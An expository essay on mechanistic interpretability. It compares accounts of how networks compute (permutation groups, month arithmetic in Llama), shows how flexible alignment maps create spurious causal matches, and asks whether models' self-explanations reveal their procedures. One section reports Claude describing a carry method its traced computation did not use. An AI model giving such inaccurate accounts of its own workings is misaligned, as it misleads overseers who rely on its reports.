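Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use representation theory, the branch of mathematics that represents permutations as matrices. On their account, each network looks up a matrix for each input, multiplies the two, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The networks differed in which matrices they learned and when, but the researchers held that they all followed this algorithm.

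Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each "matrix" is 1 or −1. They proposed that individual units detect simple facts about the product, such as whether it moves the item in position 1 to position 5. Suppose the first permutation moves that item to position 2. The product moves it to position 5 only if the second permutation moves whatever is in position 2 to position 5. A unit can test for this by giving the five intermediate positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracting the value for one permutation from the value for the other. The difference is zero if the positions match. The unit also outputs zero when the difference is negative, so a second unit with the signs reversed is needed to detect those mismatches. There are 25 such facts,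 and together they identify the product.

Permutations that share a fact of this kind form a coset, and more than 99% of the units in Stander and colleagues' networks responded mainly to the cosets of some subgroup. Their interventions also had the results they expected. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the units made no difference, while reversing only one reduced accuracy from nearly 100% to zero. Replacing the cut-off at zero with an absolute value made the networks' error even smaller. This makes sense if the units detect whether a total is zero, but the matrix account gives no reason to expect it.

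Stander and colleagues also acknowledged that most of the evidence for the matrix account was consistent with both accounts. For example, the networks' scores correlated with the quantities that matrix multiplication would produce, but the researchers proved that counting shared cosets would also produce such a correlation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. If the corners of a tetrahedron are numbered 1 to 4, every permutation of four items corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the corners and leaves the overall shape in place. Either a matrix or a list of where each corner goes can describe that movement. In Wu and colleagues' account, the units store how each permutation moves a small set of points like these corners. The first team had noticed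 the matrices and the second the cosets. A unit's weights have both properties exactly when they come from such a set of points.

This account also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. Wu and colleagues found that the common type needs five points and therefore 25 units, while the rare type needs ten points and 100 units.

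### Guarantees as a test of explanations

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues tested how much each one helps to prove about a network's accuracy. They wrote programs that take a network's weights and a proposed explanation and return an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. The simplest program ignores the explanation and tries all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but a good explanation should let a program get by with less computation.

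The shortcut first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of every other answer's. It then calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points. If the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right, but if they could reduce it by 6, the program can't count that input as correct. A false explanation can therefore lower the guarantee but can't make it false.

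Wu and colleagues ran the programs on 100 networks trained on permutations of five items:

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Sets of points | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | Not reported here |

The average for sets of points combines two very different groups of networks. The guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half of them and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks really did depart from the explanation. In some, the units for different pairs of points did not fit together as they should, and these networks also had larger errors. In others, some of the pairs were missing. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 92%.

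The coset explanation did badly because it specifies that certain totals are zero when the product has a certain property, but not how far from zero they are otherwise, so the program had to allow for the worst case. Wu and colleagues accept that a guarantee of zero is only weak evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might give a higher one. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an explanation. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, and the results showed the same pattern as before.

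Most of this dispute was about how to describe similar networks, and the three accounts were largely compatible. The clearest evidence that the networks themselves differ comes from the group that failed the test. Those networks learned the same task in the same way but did not all end up with the same circuit, although some may have a poorer version of it.

### Months in base 10

Large language models also represent months and weekdays as circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move around the circle, as the representation might suggest.

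The two procedures would give the same answers if both worked perfectly, but they have different intermediate states. Ordinary addition distinguishes 3 from 15, while moving around the circle leads to the same state for both, because both mean March. Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find the directions in the activations that carried the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the main block of units in layer 18, the starting month and the number were separately available, and interchange interventions on them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while the rate for the answer reached 100%.

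They then copied activations between different kinds of question. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February", about as reliably as it answered such questions normally. For weekdays and hours, the copying worked at least 40% of the time. Copying the other way, from "six months after August" into an addition question, made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. It never produced the name of a month, and it worked for over 60% of the month questions if both kinds of answer count as successes. Month questions with the same answer but different totals produced different numbers, which is hard to explain if the model only moves around a circle of 12. The search had handled each task separately, so it had not selected directions for their ability to carry a total between tasks.

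Llama does use circles to add, but with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 instead of 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 and 24 occupy the same place because they have the same last digit. In layer 18, 28 units, about 0.2% of the layer's total, do most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's other units left it at 86%. The circle of months appears at the end of the question, but not reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

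The pattern of mistakes fits this account. Feucht and colleagues asked about intervals of up to two full cycles:

| Task | Accuracy when the total stays within one cycle | Accuracy when it goes beyond |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

On a circle, moving from December to January is like any other move, but a model that adds first needs an extra step to convert a total above 12 into a month. When Llama gave the wrong month, the copied activations still contained the right total 63% of the time, so the difficulty often seems to lie in that conversion.

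Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the conversion happens, and they studied only one model and only questions that count forwards. To steer the answers by moving the activations around the circles, they had to make the circular components ten times larger, which suggests that other parts of the activations matter too. Still, the copying experiments are good evidence that a circular representation of months doesn't mean a model calculates with it.

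### A network that may have no compact rule

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a puzzle to test whether people could explain a network they had not chosen themselves. The network was a one-layer transformer that read two numbers from 0 to 112 and labelled the pair 0 or 1. Casper had produced the training labels with a short secret program, which used conditions such as x² < 200√y and a repeating pattern based on x^1.5. Solvers had to find the program and explain how the network worked.

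Heimersheim and Hobbhahn answered the second part in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*. They found two directions in the network's activations that each acted as a filter on the grid of possible pairs. The network gave the label 1 when a pair passed both filters. To test this, they replaced everything that was irrelevant under their explanation with values from other inputs. The network still scored about 94%, compared with 98.6% normally.

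They could not recover the secret program, and argued that the network did not contain it. The filters looked like a compressed memory of the training labels, which the network used to label the points in between. In their view, this was not a failure, because they aimed to understand the network, and the original program would not have improved their predictions of its behaviour.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper declared the puzzle solved "with an asterisk". Casper thought the explanation deserved to win, but saw the missing program as a warning to people who expect to find neat algorithms inside networks. If a network only fills in the gaps between examples, even an excellent explanation of it may teach us little about the subject it was trained on. Casper also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved boundaries between the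 two labels, even though it had learned the repeating pattern well.

Another researcher later disputed the idea that the network had no coherent algorithm, and argued that it learns which of six colour patterns each row of the grid follows and roughly where the colour changes. Four of its 1,024 units were enough to reproduce 98.7% of its labels. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a network could use rules for the patterns and memory for where the colour changes.

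The secret program shows that a rule can describe a network's behaviour well without describing its procedure. The program predicted 98.6% of the network's labels, so on the behavioural view it was a good but imperfect rule for the network. Neither account of the network's interior includes the program's steps.

### Comparing networks without interpreting them

In all these cases, researchers had to work out what each network was doing before they could say whether two networks were doing the same thing. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to compare networks before interpreting each one. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

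Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, which should leave its algorithm the same. It then asks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two sets of activations count as similar if a linear transformation can turn one into the other. Each round makes this comparison once for each network. If s is the number of times that a network is closer to its own variant in n rounds, the score is

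congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If each network is always closer to its own variant, s is 2n and the score is 0. If each is closer to its own variant only half the time, as one would expect when the networks share an algorithm, s is n and the score is 1.

Making variants also helps when a network contains information it doesn't use, such as D1 in the circuit M*. The method could scramble D1 in the variants, so that its resemblance to B1 in the circuit M would count for less.

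Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same solution had high scores, different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, and sorting and counting solutions averaged 0.01. This shows that networks with nearly the same behaviour can compute very differently, but Sun and Toneva designed these differences, so the test doesn't measure how often training produces them.

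For trained networks, Sun and Toneva used the task with Mary and John. Earlier studies had found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia models. The average similarity scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. However, two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason.

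The method doesn't require a description of the algorithm, but it does require knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant. For GPT-2 and Pythia, that information came from the earlier circuit studies. Middling scores are also hard to interpret, so the method is more convincing when scores are near 0 or 1. Two different ways of sorting scored 0.43 against each other, and GPT-2 predicting ordinary text scored 0.48 against GPT-2 identifying parts of speech.

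### When the difference matters

The best evidence that the difference matters in practice comes from how networks fail. With circles removed, Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network failed on numbers nearly opposite each other on a circle, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. Llama made mistakes with months without any such damage, and they were concentrated where its procedure has an extra step. But that study covered only Llama, with no matching model that computes by moving around the circle, so it doesn't prove that such a model would make fewer mistakes.

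The evidence on transfer to new tasks is partial. Feucht and colleagues showed that Llama uses the same few units for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, so damage that impairs its addition should also affect its answers about the calendar. This does not show that training Llama on addition would improve those answers.

The claim that two such networks would respond differently to further training is so far supported only by argument, although it would be easy to test. Suppose a developer trained Llama to answer 15 to "6 + 8 =". If Llama uses the same total to answer questions about months, its answer to "six months after August" should tend to change from February to March. A model that used separate units to move around a circle of months should still answer February.

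## Whether interventions can create the match they are meant to detect

Interchange interventions supply much of the evidence that networks with the same behaviour follow different procedures. But an examiner usually has to search for the directions to swap, and a flexible enough search might find directions that give high interchange-intervention accuracy even if the network does not contain the algorithm's variable.

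### A map that can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved how serious this problem can be. If an examiner may use any reversible alignment map, however complicated, then every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, provided that:

- the inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer keeps different inputs distinct, so the network never loses information about its input
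- in every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough units and layers to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer
- the network gets the task right

These are mild conditions for a language model. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep their inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

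The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds 27 and 64 by working out a carried digit. The network can reach only countably many states in a given layer, but a single coordinate can take uncountably many values, so a map can give every state its own number in every coordinate. Each coordinate, including the one that is supposed to hold the carry, then labels the whole input. The examiner can work out from the label "27 + 64" that the carry is 1, and can therefore say that that coordinate stands for the carry.

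Now the examiner replaces the carry coordinate with the one from 18 + 11, where the carry is 0. The carry coordinate is now labeled "18 + 11" and the others are still labeled "27 + 64". No ordinary input produces this combination, so the examiner can choose which state of the network it corresponds to. The algorithm predicts 81, the sum of 27 and 64 without the carry, so the examiner picks an unused state from which the network outputs 81. An unused state is always available because uncountably many states lead to each output and the swaps produce only countably many combinations.

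The network contributes very little to this match. It has to be able to output 81 from some state, but the map contains the algorithm's answer to every possible swap, so the construction works whether or not the network ever calculates a carry.

### Perfect scores on untrained models

The theorem proves that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained reversible neural networks to act as alignment maps for the Pythia language models on the task with Mary and John. Their algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person mentioned.

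With these maps, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because it assumes that the network performs the task correctly. The experiment shows that a trained map can supply an ability that the network lacks.

They also followed the largest model through training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but their most complex map scored nearly 100% at every stage they tested, including before training. Linear maps' scores roughly followed the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned some of the task themselves.

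In the main experiment, the same names could appear in both the training and the test sentences. When the researchers used different names for testing, they could no longer find a match in the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map, so its earlier perfect score had apparently depended on the shared names. In the trained model, the complex map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well.

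The results were similar for small networks trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. With linear maps, the variables of the circuit M were much harder to find in the third layer than in the first two. With complex maps, this difference disappeared, and even an untrained network scored above 80%. Geiger and colleagues replied to this work that reversible networks could not learn the maps that exist according to the theorem. That is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on this task, the one that keeps a copy of the first object, for which the score was about 50%. The maps for the other two were nearly perfect.

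Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Examiners who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in a more complicated way, but if they allow any map, a match is no evidence of which rule the network implements. They could look for a compromise between accuracy and simplicity, but there is no agreed way to decide how complex a map can be. Researchers who trained classifiers to read information from activations had the same argument years earlier and never settled it.

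It is unclear how much a restriction to linear maps would miss. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position. But they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly.

### Two directions that have no effect separately

Linear maps can mislead as well. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention appears to change a variable but works through a pathway the network was not using. The illusion requires two directions in the activations. The value along one direction differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other direction is dormant, meaning that the value along it is the same on all the inputs but would change the output if something activated it.

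Let u be the first of these and v the second. Suppose the network gives answer A when v is well above zero and answer B when v is well below zero. Normally v is always zero, so the network decides in some other way. The base input has (u, v) = (−1, 0) and the source has (1, 0). Swapping u does nothing because nothing depends on it, and swapping v does nothing because it is zero on both inputs. But if the examiner swaps the component along the diagonal between u and v, the new state is (0, 1), and the network gives answer A because v is now well above zero.

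Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading because it involves a direction with no effect on the output. (Geiger was an author of both papers.) A network may represent a real variable along a direction that only partly overlaps with what later layers read. In the second row of this table, for example, u and v both vary with the input and the network really does use v:

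| Case | Base (u, v) | Source (u, v) | Swap u | Swap v | Swap the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | No effect | No effect | Changes v to 1 |
| Real variable | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | No effect | Changes v to 1 | Changes v to 1 |

The diagonal swap and the useless direction u are the same in both rows, so an examiner can't use either to tell which case they are looking at. The difference is that v carries information in ordinary runs only in the second case. In this example the examiner could discover this by swapping v alone, but in a real network they would first have to know which direction v was.

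Wu and colleagues seem right that an intervention isn't misleading just because it involves a useless direction. But their reply doesn't show that a successful swap reveals what the network normally does, which is what someone checking a self-explanation needs to know.

### The gender neuron

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem is more general. An alignment map can connect any direction that separates the inputs to any direction that steers the output, even if both serve other functions and the network never connects them. They call the resulting apparent variable a parasite feature.

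They illustrate this with a model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Someone adds a neuron whose activation is −1 if the subject is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so the altered model behaves exactly like the original on every input. An examiner then tests the absurd hypothesis that the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

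To see how the test can succeed, suppose another direction in the model is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and the verb changes when this direction crosses zero. If each state is written as (gender, number), then "the man" is (−1, −1) and "the woman" is (1, −1), since both are singular. In a linear map, the direction r that the examiner reads from can differ from the direction w that they write to:

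h_new = h_base + [r · (h_source − h_base)] w

The examiner sets r = (1, 0), which reads gender, and w = (1, 1), which writes to both neurons. Swapping from "the woman" into "the man" gives (−1, −1) + 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), and the model writes "are". The swap took information from a neuron that the model doesn't use and changed the output through a direction unrelated to gender.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can do this whenever two conditions hold. The inputs fall into two groups that are far enough apart along one direction, relative to the spread within each group, and another direction steers the output. The spread matters because a swap between two masculine subjects should not change the verb.

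They also tested the hypothesis on ordinary language models, which have no added neuron but have directions that separate masculine subjects from feminine ones. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5B, their map made the verb predicted by the absurd rule about 17 times more likely relative to the alternative. This mistake is harmless because nobody would propose such a rule and the model's ordinary outputs refute it. The same kind of mistake is more dangerous when the hypothesis is plausible and agrees with every ordinary output.

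### The carried digit in Llama

One plausible hypothesis of this kind is that Llama-3.1-8B carries a digit when it adds. The model gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right, and a published benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that it might use a carry. If it does, replacing the carry of 1 in 27 + 64 with the carry of 0 from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier attempts using rotations had failed to find a variable whose replacement had this effect.

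Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two coordinates. It worked well on new sums, especially in layer 20. An examiner who looked only at the score would probably have concluded that the carry was already in the activations and that rotations were too simple to find it.

The researchers then plotted the two coordinates. Sums with a carry separated cleanly from sums without one along one diagonal, but the answer changed only when the researchers moved the state along the other diagonal, at right angles to the first. For comparison, they plotted a variable that the Pythia model should have, which matches a verb to a singular or plural subject. In that plot, singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

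They also removed both coordinates from Llama's activations and let the calculation continue:

| Removed from layer 20 | Accuracy on two-digit addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
| The two directions found by the map | 98.8% |
| Two random directions, average of ten trials | 99.12% |

If Llama normally got its carry from these directions, removing them should have caused errors in many of the sums that involve a carry. The drop of 0.3 percentage points was a little larger than the usual variation between random removals, but far too small to reflect errors in many of those sums.

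This kind of test can miss a real variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of a model may compensate for the part that was removed, as in the small network with two copies of its input. A large drop in accuracy also would not prove that a variable was real, because the variable might be a parasite that connects two directions the model needs for separate reasons.

Another of their experiments makes the high score on the carry even harder to trust. They trained the same kind of map to make a carry change the answer by a number other than ten, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number from 1 to 9. Nobody thinks that Llama has a mechanism for adding seven whenever there is a carry. This does not prove that the match for ten is parasitic, because a map could misuse a real carry in the same way. But because the method scores this high on false hypotheses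 too, its high score for ten is poor evidence that Llama adds ten when there is a carry.

The definition of a parasite is also less exact than the theorem, because it requires the two directions to be "causally independent", a term the paper uses informally. The term is clear enough for gender and verb number, but less clear for addition, where a carry should affect the tens digit. The case against the carry therefore rests on the geometry, the removal test and the false hypotheses together. Llama may still represent a carry non-linearly, which none of these tests rules out.

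### Restricting the map and changing the comparison

Allowing only rotations blocks the construction in Sutter and colleagues' proof and makes parasites harder to find. With a rotation, the intervention has to read and write along the same direction, so it can't amplify a weak signal. In the gender neuron example, a swap along the diagonal moves "the man" only to (0, 0), on the boundary between "is" and "are". But if the neuron's activations were −3 and +3, the same swap would move the state from (−3, −1) to (0, 2), and the model would write "are".

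Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that rotations can find parasites whenever the groups are far enough apart relative to the distance needed to change the output. This may already happen in practice, because rotations had about as much effect as the more flexible maps when they tested the absurd rule about gender on GPT-2 Medium. Restricting the maps to rotations is still worthwhile, but a match found with a rotation needs further evidence, and a failure to find one doesn't show that the variable is missing.

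An examiner can also run the same search on networks with random weights, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. This check would have exposed the complex maps in the Pythia experiment, because they scored 100% on untrained models. It is less likely to catch a parasite, which depends on a direction that steers the output in an organised way. Training may produce such a direction without producing the hypothesised variable, so a parasite could easily score better on the trained network than on the random ones.

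A better comparison for parasites is a false hypothesis about the same trained network, such as the rule that a carry adds seven. If the search matches false hypotheses as closely as it matches the proposed one, its score should count as very weak evidence. But the examiner has to choose false hypotheses that are about as easy to match as the proposed one, and there is no general method for doing this.

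### Checking every step

Another safeguard is to require that each step of an explanation be correct and that the steps fit together, instead of comparing only final outputs. Such requirements are sometimes called compositional axioms. Geiger and colleagues include one in their account, which requires interventions on separate variables to combine properly. For instance, changing two variables should have the same effect in either order.

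This excludes some badly organised explanations, but not the maps in the theorem. Those maps are built to give every variable the right value after every combination of earlier swaps, so they would pass a check of each step as well as of the output. A parasite can also pass if the examiner checks its two halves separately. The state shows whether there is a carry, and changing it changes the tens digit, but the first fact does not explain the second when the network runs normally.

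To catch this, an examiner would have to test the connection without using the alignment map to create it. They could change the input so that a carry appears, hold the direction that supposedly represents the carry at its old value, and see whether the steering direction still changes later in the network. If it does, something other than the supposed carry direction is changing it. This test would be useful, but the examiner would first have to separate the two directions, and backup pathways could confuse the result here too.

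### New inputs and new tasks

Testing on new inputs catches maps that have memorised their training examples, as the experiment with new names did. It is much less effective against parasites. In one of Sutter, Yao and colleagues' experiments, Llama had to classify the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" as positive or negative. They trained a map to make the answer depend on whether the subject was food or entertainment, which should be irrelevant. Swaps between the two kinds of subject still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other when the sentences used nouns and adjectives that were not in the map's training data.

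The parasite worked on new words because Llama has general ways to distinguish food from entertainment and to express positive or negative sentiment, and only the link between them was artificial. More trials would not rule out a parasite either, because a certificate of the kind He and colleagues developed could correctly guarantee that swaps succeed more than 90% of the time even if the variable was a parasite.

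In their reply to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues propose a more demanding standard, which is that a good explanation should help people predict what the network will do in situations they haven't examined, including after further training. As with M*, they accept an unrestricted match as implementation in a minimal sense, and they even see the proof as a way to control a network in the algorithm's terms. But a claim that is true in this sense may explain very little.

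They argue that this requires the map to pick out states that are natural to how the network works. Suppose a model can judge whether a price lies between two others, and an examiner uses prices in Canadian dollars to find variables for the two comparisons. If the model uses a general method, the same variables should take the right values for prices in Turkish lira. If the map only lists the right answers for dollars, there is no reason to expect this. The failure of the untrained Pythia model on new names fits the argument well.

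The sentiment experiment shows that the standard has to require more than successful swaps on new inputs. It is more useful to test whether the proposed variable predicts what the network does when nobody intervenes. For instance, Llama makes more mistakes on longer sums. If it uses the carry variable identified with the map, the tens digit in those sums should tend to be wrong by one when the variable has the wrong value. If the mistakes are unrelated to the variable, Llama probably doesn't use it.

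Feucht and colleagues' study of months comes close to meeting this standard. They did not train their search to carry totals from questions about months into ordinary addition, so the search is unlikely to have created that match. The model's mistakes also fit their explanation.

A critic could say that this criterion gives up the causal view, because it tests a claim about procedure by predictions of behaviour. Procedures that give the same answers may still differ in their errors or in how they respond to further training. But the criterion could not distinguish two procedures that never differed in any of these ways.

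### Whether neurons are the right units

Independent evidence about how networks store information could help researchers choose which maps to allow. The usual reason for rotating activations is that single neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts. Some researchers still think that neurons have a special role in storing information. Sutter and colleagues note that most of the evidence for this is indirect, such as unusually large activations that line up with single neurons, although Andrej Karpathy showed in 2015 that a single neuron in a language model could carry meaningful information.

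If each neuron generally has one main function, that is a good reason to try swapping whole neurons before searching for other directions. The network's design determines what its neurons are, so researchers have no map to train and less opportunity to create a match. Swapping whole neurons would also block the parasite in the gender-neuron example, provided that the model stored number in separate neurons. Copying the gender neuron would then have no effect, and copying the number neurons would replace one singular value with another.

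Even that would not justify allowing only whole-neuron swaps. A neuron can serve a single function while the variable an examiner wants is spread over many neurons. In Llama, for example, 28 neurons in one layer perform most of the addition. In the task with two pairs of objects, an earlier study found M's variables only after rotating the activations, and whole-neuron swaps generally scored worst in Sutter and colleagues' experiments too. Examiners also often intervene on the running total that each layer of a language model adds to, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues did, and findings about neurons inside the layers may not apply to that total.

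A neuron can also have a clear meaning without the network using it for the task in question. The gender neuron, for example, has a clear meaning but no effect. A successful whole-neuron swap is stronger evidence than a trained map with the same score, because the examiner had less freedom to produce the result. If the swap fails, the variable may still be there in a form that single neurons don't reveal.

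## Whether a network's own account is evidence about its inner workings

An evaluator who can't tell from the outside how a network works can also ask it. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku after tracing how it added 36 and 59. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the model used parallel paths, one that estimated the total and another that worked out the last digit exactly. If the first path puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a final 5, the answer has to be 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1.

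The two procedures give the same answer to every sum when done without mistakes. Claude's account is therefore a good one on the behavioural view, but on the causal view it is wrong about the step that matters. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so a carry could exist elsewhere in the network. A simpler explanation is that Claude may have learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic "in its head".

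The account also contains nothing specific to Claude. Someone who had never used Claude could have guessed that it carries the 1, since that is how most people learn to add. A self-explanation is evidence about a network's procedure only if it is better than such a guess.

### Comparing a model with an outsider

To test whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks, researchers compare its account of itself with an account by an outsider who has seen the same examples of its behaviour:

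advantage = accuracy of the model's account − accuracy of the outsider's account

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made a similar comparison with people in 1977. They asked some people why they had acted as they did and asked others to guess the reasons. The guesses were about as accurate as the explanations, which suggests that the first group were also relying on common beliefs about what influences behaviour. Similarly, Mayne and colleagues found that a language model's own explanations were only slightly more useful for predicting its answers than a different model's explanations.

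In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character, without writing the answers out. Each model predicted its own answers better than other models trained on the same facts about it. The models struggled with long answers, such as stories.

A model could make these predictions by working out its answer in the usual way and then picking out the second character. A network that adds in columns and one that counts up would both predict that the second digit of 27 + 64 is 1, so this kind of privileged access can't distinguish procedures that give the same output. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes from a newer benchmark that leading models have privileged access to their own policies. The same limit applies there, because a policy describes how outputs depend on inputs.

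Researchers also disagree about whether introspection requires privileged access. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) discuss a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks each word, and count this as a minimal example of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model must be more reliable about itself than an outsider could be with the same amount of computation or less. If the model infers its temperature from how erratic its writing looks, anyone who reads the writing can do the same. An evaluator should prefer the stricter standard, because a report that an outsider could have written adds no evidence.

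### Comparing a model with its near-twins

A model may seem to have privileged access only because the model it is compared with is too different from it. For example, a model from another company may do worse simply because it learned from different text. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by comparing 21 open models of varying similarity, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

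They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. For two nearly identical sentences, S₁ and S₂, of which only one was grammatical, the model's direct preference was

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one reply. They then compared each model's replies with the direct preferences of every model, including its own.

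If a model had privileged access, its replies should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched those of very similar models, but Song and colleagues found no such effect. The more alike two models were, the better one's replies matched the other's probabilities, and being the same model made no detectable further difference. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, led to the same conclusion.

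This is good evidence against privileged access in models that haven't been trained to describe themselves. But a question about grammar has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the model, so a model might answer it from what it has read about English, even if it could examine its own probabilities when a question required that.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on questions that are about a network and nothing else. In one task, the models had to describe features of Llama-3.1-8B, which are directions in its activations that respond to certain kinds of text. A feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", for instance, might get the description "city names". The explainer models received a feature's direction as part of their input. After training, the researchers tested them on new features and on whole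 activations, which they had not trained on:

| Model writing the descriptions | Score on new features | Score on whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model under study | 76 | 50 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77 | 49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77 | 47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a translation learned in advance | 74 | 34 |
| No model, copying the description of the most similar training feature | 59 | 39 |

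Scores are out of 100. For new features, they measure how well a description matched a reference description. For whole activations, they measure how well the description predicted when the activation pattern would occur.

Llama-3.1-8B described its own features much better than Qwen3-8B and the far larger Llama-3.1-70B did, and Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They found similar patterns when models had to predict the effects of interventions or of deleting words from the input. But Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. The 70B model also improved greatly when the researchers first trained a mapping from the smaller model's activations to those of the 70B model. The advantage therefore seems to come from storing information in a similar format, which closely related models also do. An auditor who doesn't trust a model's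 reports about itself could have a closely related model write the descriptions instead.

### Reporting preferences learned from choices

Another way to rule out guesswork is to train a model to follow a rule that nobody could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as a Macbeth who is choosing between condos. The condos differ in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. Macbeth always picks the condo with the higher total:

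total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights and x₁ to x₅ are the condo's attributes, converted to a common scale. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character but never showed them the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute when choosing for a given character.

The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind GPT-4o's actual choices, and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before the researchers instilled the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models weren't relying on common sense about condos. Training the models further on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved their reports about preferences the researchers had not instilled.

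These results show that a model can state a rule that it learned only from examples. But an outsider can also recover the weights from the model's choices. The researchers scored the reports against weights they had estimated this way, using 50 new choices per character. These estimates had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the weights the researchers had tried to instil. An evaluator who can collect that many choices may not need the report.

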